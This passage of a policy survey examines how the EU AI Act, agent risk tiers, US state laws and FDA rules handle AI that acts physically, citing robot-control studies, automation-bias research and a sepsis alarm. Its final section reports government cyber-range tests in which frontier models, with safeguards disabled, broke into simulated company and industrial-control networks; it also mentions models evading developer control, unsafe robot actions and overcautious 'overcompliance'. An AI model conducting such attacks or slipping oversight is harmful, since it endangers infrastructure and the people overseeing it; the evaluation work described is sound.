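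The product route generally follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. If that law lets manufacturers assess their own products by applying harmonised standards, the Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI. But the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI.

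The European standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still under development. ISO/IEC TS 22440 had also been under development in spring 2026.

### Dates and duties after the Omnibus

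The Omnibus became law on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. These are the main dates for AI in physical systems as they stand in December 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicated duties companies may skip |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned |
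| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for products in Annex I, a year later than planned, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The European Union's largest change was to move machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. High-risk AI in a Section A product has to meet the Act's duties directly. Very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products, which include cars, aircraft and trains. Lawmakers instead bring similar requirements into each sector's own rules. The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering the technical duties as well as quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. The level of protection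 must be consistent with the AI Act.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. From August 2028, the maker of an AI insulin controller will have to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, although one conformity assessment can cover both. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports continuing efforts to keep devices from falling under several frameworks.

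As a result, the AI Act's duties will apply directly to job screening software but not to AI in cars, aircraft or factory robots. Separate, detailed safety laws cover those machines, so the difference does not mean that lawmakers consider them safer. But it does make the Act a poor precedent for a single, stricter set of rules for AI that acts physically.

A transition rule will also delay the Act's effect on products. If a company has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before its duties start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting them. A significant design change ends the exemption. An insulin controller that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties. The rule spares companies from recertifying old products but gives them a reason to postpone improvements.

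### Complaints about duplication, and about the remedy

Companies complained that the AI Act made them prove the same things twice. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus more cosmetic than substantive and thinks it mainly gave the EU more time.

Lawmakers reply in the Omnibus that the AI Act covers risks that product laws may miss, such as bias, unpredictable behavior and attacks on models. Companies can add these risks to their existing risk management and quality systems instead of creating new ones. The Commission must also specify where a product law already provides equal protection, so that companies do not have to meet the matching requirement in the AI Act.

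Raposo's criticism is fair for most of Section A, because the main duties have not changed and the promised relief depends on decisions the Commission has until August 2027 to make. It is less convincing for machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French organization that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of an AI safety component under the AI Act and of the whole machine under machinery law.

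The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the same change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, they argue that it leaves workers' protections uncertain until August 2028. They imagine a forklift with AI emergency braking that fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

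The duties for machinery would have been delayed even without its move to Section B, because the same Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for every Annex I product. The Machinery Regulation will apply sooner, from January 2027. It requires self-evolving systems to record data about their safety decisions and manufacturers to keep the data for a year.

But those records exist to show compliance when a national authority asks for them. The regulation does not give the driver or a safety representative a right to see them, so Ståhl and Romani have identified a gap. The gap may be wider if the braking model stopped learning before sale, because the manufacturer could argue that the recording rule does not apply. When the Commission writes the new machinery requirements, it could close the gap by requiring logs for all AI safety components and letting accident investigators and workers' representatives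 see them.

Ståhl and Romani also warn that any further narrowing of the definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like AI-supported braking. The current text seems unlikely to exclude them, because brakes exist to prevent injury and their failure would endanger people.

Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards to show they meet the new requirements. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They are right about the law, but a good standard would still help a manufacturer that wants to build a safer brake.

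### Agents that have no fixed purpose

The high-risk rules work best when a company sells AI for a stated purpose. An AI agent, which can plan and carry out tasks with many tools, may not have a stated purpose. Suppose a software company sells a general office agent, and an engineer at a water plant connects it to the controls that set the disinfectant dose. The seller never intended the agent to be a safety component, but a mistake by the agent could now make people ill.

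Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so the plant would need to produce the risk analysis, the documentation and the conformity assessment. This would be difficult because the plant did not build the agent and may know little about how it fails.

Under the Omnibus, the original seller has to help by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the seller has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough to avoid the duty, and most sellers of general agents have good reason to include one.

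The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs. The plant could refuse to connect the agent without such an agreement. That would be sensible, but it depends on the engineer recognizing that the connection has legal consequences, and someone who adds a tool to an agent in five minutes may not think of it as putting a safety component into service.

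The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies in the codes that describe what a notified body is competent to assess. The agentic AI code helps authorities find a qualified assessor once a system needs one, but it does not make any agent high-risk.

The Commission can also add uses to Annex III as new dangers appear. This is workable for recognizable products, such as an agent sold to operate chemical plants, but works less well for a general agent whose uses change whenever a customer connects another tool. Scoring schemes for agents, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, are based on what an agent can do instead of what its seller intended, so connecting an agent to a pump would change its score immediately. The AI Act could achieve something similar if plants had to repeat their hazard analysis before giving an agent access to any control that could endanger people.

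## Risk tiers proposed for AI agents and general-purpose models

Scoring an agent by what it can do doesn't require knowing what its seller intended, but someone still has to turn the scores into requirements. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, covers agents that companies build for their own use. An assessor scores each agent on twelve dimensions, and the scores place it in one of three tiers.

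### How ARC scores a physical agent

Each dimension gets 1 point for low risk, 2 for medium or 3 for high. The table shows the criteria for a score of 3 and ARC's illustrative scores for three types of agent. The physical agent stands for systems such as driverless cars, surgical robots and industrial automation. The autonomous software agent might resolve customer service tickets by itself. The decision support system only gives advice, for example to a doctor.

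| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Physical agent | Autonomous software agent | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No oversight in real time | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| System reach | Access to other domains or outside systems | 1 | 2 | 1 |
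| Blast radius | Harm to the whole enterprise or the public | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Control authority | Command of a fleet of agents | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or highly valuable data | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combining data across sessions, or inferring new facts | 1 | 2 | 2 |
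| Data egress paths | Several tools or outside routes by which data can leave | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | 23 | 28 | 17 |
| **Average** | | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.42 |
| **Tier** | | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that answers customer tickets has a higher total score than a surgical robot. Several of the dimensions concern data, so a robot that handles few sensitive files scores low on them, however badly it could injure someone.

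An agent's tier depends on its highest score rather than its total. A 3 on any dimension puts it in Tier 3, the highest, as does an autonomy level of L5, at which the user can only watch. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes in Tier 2, and only an agent with twelve 1s can be in Tier 1. ARC also sets a cutoff of 1.5 for the average, but this never changes the tier, because any agent that averages 1.5 or more must have a score above 1. The physical agent has four 3s, any one of which would put it in Tier 3.

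Physical action isn't one of the twelve dimensions, so it matters only when it makes an agent's effects wider or harder to undo. A small robot arm that sorts soft toys into bins and waits for a person to approve each movement would score 1 for autonomy, blast radius and reversibility, and would probably end up in Tier 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, by contrast, adds a fixed number of points for physical action.

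### Averages and extremes

An average can hide one extreme score, which is the reason for ignoring it. The decision support system averages 1.42, below the cutoff, even though it may handle medical records. A furnace controller with a 3 for irreversible actions and 1s for the other eleven scores would average 1.17, the same as ARC's example of a knowledge assistant, which answers questions from company documents and has ten 1s and two 2s.

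The opposite rule also has a drawback, because it puts very different systems in the same tier. Four of ARC's seven example types are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. An agent that remembered a user's preferred date format for months could score 3 for persistence and be placed in the top tier with the surgical robot. ARC's rationale is that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That principle makes sense for irreversible harm but is a poor fit for long-term memory.

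Tier 3 controls include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and possibly board approval. These could suit a surgical robot or an AI medical adviser, but they omit the independent limits and fallback states that matter most for physical machines. A company would learn more from the individual scores than from the tier.

The illustrative scores also show how much discretion assessors have. The example transaction agent, which can make purchases and payments, scores 1 for action authority. The rubric gives that score to "read-only or advisory" systems and gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Changing that one score would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Similarly, the physical agent scores only 2 on the criterion that includes "continuous autonomous feedback loops", although that phrase describes a closed loop well. ARC acknowledges that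 scoring is subjective. If its own examples depart from the rubric, a company that wants lighter requirements could easily do the same.

ARC's rules assign a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it. This helps with a problem for any actuation threshold, which is how to treat a program that sends requests to another program that runs a pump. The planning agent remains subject to scrutiny even if another agent carries out the physical step.

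### Tiers based on expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiers for the most advanced general-purpose models based directly on the likelihood and severity of harm. The memo draws on a meeting of experts organized by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. For example, society might accept an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm, but reject chances of 95% and 5%. If assessors can't estimate these probabilities, they would use representative scenarios or, if those fail too, tests of what the model can do.

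The tiers would also include safety buffers for measurement error. Suppose a higher tier starts at a 1% yearly chance of a death, and estimates can be wrong by half a percentage point. A system with an estimated chance of 0.7% would then go into the higher tier. Caputo and colleagues want larger buffers as the risk rises.

Under this approach, physical action would matter only if it changed the likelihood or severity of harm. This is attractive in principle, but both are hard to estimate, as they are for rare software failures. Caputo and colleagues think the method suits cybersecurity because small attacks will probably come before large ones and many victims will report them. It might also suit warehouse robots, because bumps and near misses are far more common than deaths. It suits chemical plants less well, because a plant may run for decades without a small explosion to learn from.

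The memo also recommends assessing models again after release, because new software built around an old model can make it more capable. Connecting the model to a robot seems to be such a change, but the developer may never hear about it.

*Physical AI*, the October 2026 survey, sets out five illustrative risk tiers, all of which include machines that move. A system's tier depends on the severity of harm, people's exposure to that harm, the tools attached to the system, its autonomy, the reliability of its safeguards and the vulnerability of its users.

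| Tier | Example | Focus of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Supervised desktop sorting with no sharp, hot or heavy tools | Basic product safety, instructions and controlled updates |
| Low | Industrial robot behind tested guards and interlocks | Machinery assessment, tests of the guards and safe maintenance |
| Moderate | Speed-limited transport of goods where people work | Speed and route limits, stopping tests and monitoring |
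| High | Close work with people, hazardous household tasks, or helping to move elderly people | Independent evaluation, safeguards during operation and incident reports |
| Very high | Driving in traffic, invasive surgery, or control of critical infrastructure | Rigorous assurance, independent review and continued supervision |

The two schemes classify the guarded industrial robot differently. ARC would probably put it in Tier 3 because no one supervises each movement. The survey puts it in the second-lowest tier because the guards keep people away during automatic operation, even though contact with it could cause severe injury. If the factory removed the guards so that people could work beside the robot, it would move to the survey's high tier.

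The survey's result is more sensible, but its assessor must be able to judge whether a guard works, while an ARC assessor only needs to see that the robot runs unsupervised. The survey's categories have no legal force and don't correspond to those in the EU's AI Act.

### Three state laws with other triggers

California, New York and Montana have passed AI laws whose duties don't depend on physical action or a risk score. The sources for these laws are AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law; the amending bill published by the New York State Assembly (2026); and the enrolled text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

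| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Montana, Right to Compute Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Critical infrastructure under the full or partial control of a "critical" AI system |
| Who has the duty | The developer | The developer | The deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI |
| Main duties | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Write a reasonable risk management policy |
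| Extra duty above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | The same | None |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | April 2025 |

New York substantially amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

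California and New York both define an AI model as one whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", and then treat the two alike. Their idea of catastrophic risk does include physical harm. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. But the model must also have done one of three things:

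- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acted without it in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The laws deal better with an AI that behaves like a criminal than with one that makes a fatal mistake. If a frontier model running a chemical plant mistakenly opened a valve and released gas that killed 60 people, the accident could fall outside the definition despite the death toll. The model would not have helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a person who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter but probably not of murder or assault.

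Smaller accidents can still count as "critical safety incidents," which include loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or injury. Neither law defines loss of control, so a robot that kept moving after a stop command might qualify, but one that correctly carried out a model's bad plan might not.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that laws like these avoid classifying each system, because their duties depend on the developer instead. But they may miss dangerous agents from smaller companies. For example, a small firm that trained a modest model to drive cranes would have no duties under either law.

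Montana's act comes closest to an actuation threshold, since its duty applies only when an AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility. The AI must also make a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define, or be a substantial factor in one. The act excludes AI that performs a "narrow procedural task", and a company might argue that adjusting a valve is such a task.

Another exclusion covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, make recommendations or generate "other content", if an acceptable use policy bans unlawful content. The exclusion clearly applies to a chatbot that advises a plant's operators. The wording also leaves room for a company to claim that a language model writing commands for a pump is generating "other content", though a court could well reject that because the exclusion seems to be about informing people.

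Montana places a very light duty on deployers. A deployer must write its policy "after deploying the system", but the act sets no deadline and no penalty for failing to write one. The policy must consider a recognized risk framework, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The codified text, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), lists a standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001.

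MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the first version of the bill required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this requirement. Without it, the act covers a sensible group of systems but does little to make them safer.

### Tests of language models directing robots

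All of these schemes have trouble with a general-purpose model that a customer buys and then connects to a machine. Until recently this problem was mostly hypothetical, because language models were poor at controlling robots, but several studies from 2026 suggest that it now deserves attention.

Researchers distinguish two ways for a model to run a robot. In direct control, the model chooses the movements itself. In indirect control, it writes code, or trains and directs other software that moves the robot.

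*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested direct robot control on the 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the motion targets without a separately trained motion controller. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average and ranked above 40 published robot control programs. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash did much worse with the same interface, so the result doesn't apply to language models in general. Astra also performed poorly on precise and coordinated movements.

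The researchers then ran trials on real robots but had to halt them because of unsafe actions. A model can evidently outscore every other model on a benchmark and still be unfit to control a machine near people. Capability tests used to set a risk tier would need to measure dangerous failures as well as successes.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reviews tests in which Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations, although the work took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. In an assembly task, Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 all succeeded every time. According to the review, direct control is improving but is still less reliable than indirect control. Simulations may miss defects of real robots, such as sagging arms and sensors that drift out of calibration.

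*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compared four models on another benchmark, RoboColiseum. Three had nearly perfect scores for following instructions, but all four scored lower on handling objects than on anything else. A buyer who tests a model by talking to it will see that it understands the task, and may wrongly assume that it can also carry the task out safely.

The most useful study for assurance is *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), in which a language model assigned jobs to a group of robots. Giving the model a list of the robots' skills improved its plans, but it still made unsafe assignments at a rate of 23% to 29%. The researchers then added a conventional program that checked each assignment against fixed rules before any robot could act, which eliminated the unsafe assignments.

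The researchers also injected eight faults into a live simulation. The checking program stopped all eight, whereas without it all eight got through and six made a robot move. This is a small sample, since a checker that missed 30% of faults would still catch eight in a row about 6% of the time. But the checker also caught every fault in the study's two main test setups, and engineers can read its rules but not the model's reasoning. The study concludes that language models can help with planning but should not have the authority to execute the plans, which is very close to Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards.

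The study leaves open whether handwritten rules can keep up as robots gain more skills. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes the opposite risk, "overcompliance", in which a model directing a humanoid robot is so cautious that it disrupts useful work. Workers who lose patience with constant stops may look for ways around the safety rules.

### Why intended use is a weak basis for classification

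Suppose a developer sells a general model for writing and coding and never intends it to move anything. A robotics firm, the integrator, connects the model to a robotic arm that unloads boxes. A warehouse company, the operator, uses the arm, which hits an employee.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's reliance on intended use works badly for agents, because an agent's tools and permissions can change after sale and the legal duties may not change with them. They describe two trials in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. If moving to another office can matter that much, a developer cannot learn much from its own tests about how the model will behave when it controls a robot arm.

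Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a developer that advertises its model's ability to control robots could not avoid the high-risk classification by excluding that use in its terms.

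Classifying systems by intended use has the advantage that a company knows its obligations before it sells a product. If the tier depended on every machine a model could be connected to, a developer would have to treat each general-purpose model as if it controlled surgical robots, cranes and chemical plants. No developer could test all of those uses, and most customers will never connect the model to a machine.

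A developer's own policies can also forbid customers to control physical equipment with its models. California and New York require frontier developers to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but don't require them to set any. A published ban would make the rule clear to customers, and the developer could cut off those it caught breaking it, but it couldn't stop violations it didn't notice.

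### Developer, integrator or operator

*Physical AI* divides engineering duties according to what each party supplies or changes. The table applies this division to the warehouse arm and also lists what each party might not know.

| Party | Duties in the survey | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model's capabilities, limitations and versions | That anyone has connected the model to an arm |
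| Robot maker | Deal with mechanical and electrical hazards | Which model will send the commands |
| Integrator | Validate the interfaces and operating limits | How staff will work around the arm in practice |
| Operator | Maintain the safeguards and the procedures for stepping in | How the model fails |
| Maintenance provider | Track updates and changes that affect safety | Why the integrator chose the original limits |

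The case for putting the main duty on the developer is that it has the most expertise and can improve a model for every customer at once. This works well for general faults, such as a tendency to ignore instructions to stop, but less well for the arm's speed or the width of the aisle, which the developer has never seen. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models reflects a similar priority. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unsafe control of machinery is not one of them, although developers must also look for other large-scale risks.

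The operator decides what the system may do each day. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the AI Act requires little of operators on performance beyond monitoring and keeping logs, because operators may have the most control over an agent in use. But they warn against giving duties to companies that lack the information or technical access to carry them out. A warehouse manager, for example, can keep people out of the aisle but probably cannot judge whether a model will mistake a reflection for a gap between boxes.

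The integrator seems best placed to take on the main duty because it picks the model, the arm and the limits, and is the first party that can test them together. It should carry out the hazard analysis before the arm starts work and repeat it after changing the model, the gripper or the permitted speed. The developer would have to supply information about known failures, and the operator would have to keep the arm within the conditions that the integrator tested. The AI Act already takes a similar approach to companies that change a system's purpose.

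This division does not work when the operator is also the integrator and has nobody who can do a hazard analysis. Requiring an outside assessor would help if the model ran a pump that could endanger people, but would be excessive for a pump that waters flower beds. *Physical AI*'s tiers would distinguish these cases better than ARC's, which would probably put both pumps in Tier 3 if they ran unsupervised.

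Robot makers can build in limits on speed, force and movement that apply whichever model sends the commands, so this protection doesn't depend on anyone else's skill. These makers are already subject to machinery law. By contrast, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies that make tools for agents often fall outside the AI Act's main categories, so only contracts govern what they share.

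*Physical AI* recommends a similar separation between proposing an action and permitting it. The robot's own safety software should reject a command if a joint is near its limit or the force is too high. Commands should also expire, so that the robot enters a safe state if the model stops responding. Expiry is particularly important for a language model running on a distant server, because its commands may be based on where a box was several seconds ago.

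*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) cites government guidance that recommends requiring human approval for agents that control devices and giving them only the permissions they need. In a busy warehouse, restricting permissions is probably more reliable than requiring approval, for the same reasons that other fixed limits are.

Liability law may give all these companies a further reason to be careful. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and addresses safety-relevant updates. According to *Physical AI*, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But a claim can only follow an injury, and a court will need records to work out whether the model, the arm or the settings caused it. The survey recommends recording the model version, what the system perceived, decided and did, and any human intervention.

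Regulators would struggle to check each connection between a model and a robot. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, covering everything from research policy to enforcement. National authorities will do much of the inspection, but they also compete for scarce specialists. Robot makers could help by keeping the command interface locked until the installer records who carried out the hazard analysis and what limits apply. An installer could still enter false information, but would know that making the connection required a safety check.

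## Physical harm from software that controls no machine

Software that nobody connects to a machine can still injure people if they act on its wrong advice, or if it breaks into a network and reaches a machine that way. A physical actuation threshold would place the software under lighter oversight in both cases. A safety check done when someone connects a model to a robot would not cover it either.

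### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust software too much and to discount information that contradicts it. The FDA warns about such excessive trust in closed-loop devices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

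In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% cutoff. The move corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgment in 38. These harmful changes made up about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was right in some of those assessments, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of its wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

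An older experiment found a much stronger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

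Experience made people harder to mislead, but the least experienced may also have the most to gain from a model's advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but made no difference to those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

Dratsch and colleagues set their simulated AI to be wrong 30% of the time, an error rate few hospitals would tolerate for long. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a more accurate tool in a randomized crossover trial, in which pathologists worked both with and without it. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and its error misled the pathologist in 12 of them, or about 23 per 10,000 assisted readings. The tool also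 more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. Keeping such a tool off the market because of automation bias would probably harm more patients than it protected.

People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A warning label that makes users more suspicious might therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

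A developer could instead have the software withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 125 to see inaccurate AI predictions and 134 to have those predictions withheld. Withholding them recovered some of the lost accuracy, mostly by reducing unnecessary treatment. But clinicians became more likely to undertreat patients, perhaps because they took the absence of a prediction as reassurance. Clinicians with experience of AI did not show this effect.

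### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

The Epic Sepsis Model is designed to warn hospital staff when a patient shows signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its main weakness was also that it failed to give warnings. Many American hospitals were already using the model, which is part of Epic's medical records software. Epic had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget.

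Researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation of the model in 2021, using records from 2018 and 2019. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute summarizes the results. Of 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%). It sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, or about 6,900. At most 843 of these involved sepsis, so roughly seven in eight alerts were false.

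Epic replied that hospitals can adjust the model to miss fewer patients or to raise fewer false alarms. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes the company's estimate that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. If so, it helped some people, about one for every 38 hospitalizations with alerts.

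The model missed 1,709 patients, but many of them may still have received prompt treatment because a nurse noticed a fever. A missed alert causes harm only if staff would have acted sooner without the software, for example if they had stopped checking patients themselves because they relied on it. The evaluation couldn't measure how often that happened.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) evaluated the model using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and found that it predicted sepsis no better than chance. The model may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood test, in which case its predictions gave them little new information.

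Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, have since reviewed outside tests of Epic's prediction tools for sepsis and other conditions. They found 22 studies up to August 2025, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. Hospitals had relied on the sepsis model for years by then, but according to TechTarget, the researchers did the review because nobody had systematically evaluated how these widely used tools perform in practice.

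### When US law exempts clinical advice

American law regulates some medical software that only gives advice, as the FDA's rule on insulin recommendations shows. But in 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, issued on 29 January, replaced one issued 23 days earlier.

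Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns. A tool that does will generally remain a device, according to CITI Program, a training organization.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software for patients or caregivers does not qualify.
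4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The law firm Covington gives the wording of the last three conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls software that meets all four "non-device" decision support, and the FDA does not regulate it as a medical device. All other decision support software is "device" decision support and falls under the same system of risk classes as a pump. The lung pathology tool would be a device because it analyzes images. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug to a doctor might be exempt.

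The law firm Frier Levitt lists what the FDA recommends for meeting the fourth condition. The software or its label should state the intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to National Law Review, the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Before 2026, urgency alone could disqualify a program. Under the new guidance, urgency is mostly one factor in whether a doctor has a real chance to review the advice. A sepsis alarm that gave only a score, with no reasons, would probably still fail.

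Reviewability is a better criterion than actuation for this kind of software because it concerns whether a person can catch a mistake. Its weakness is that the law depends on what the software is intended to enable, and a doctor who can review the reasons for a recommendation may not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing those reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below what people achieved on their own.

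The FDA could ask for a test of how often typical users reject deliberately wrong recommendations. *Stuck on Suggestions* produced a useful estimate from only 560 assessments, so such a test need not be expensive. But the FDA cannot require one for software that Congress has placed outside its authority.

### AI models that break into networks

Software can also cause harm by sending commands to machines that nobody meant it to control. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

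| Range | Model and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| | A newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not solved |
| | The newer version, May 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
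| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Solved in every completed run |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | Never solved |

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems of the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that this failure is therefore little evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was the first model to finish the range. It made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even 7% would matter to a plant if an attacker can keep trying.

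The conditions favored the models. In the April and May tests, AISI told them to attack and gave them access to the network. The networks were small and undefended, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. A real plant may also have an independent shutdown system, which an intruder would have to defeat separately to cause an explosion.

AISI built Zero Energy partly to answer such objections. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several remaining limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's own protections. Security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to incidents. A configuration mistake also gave the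 models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

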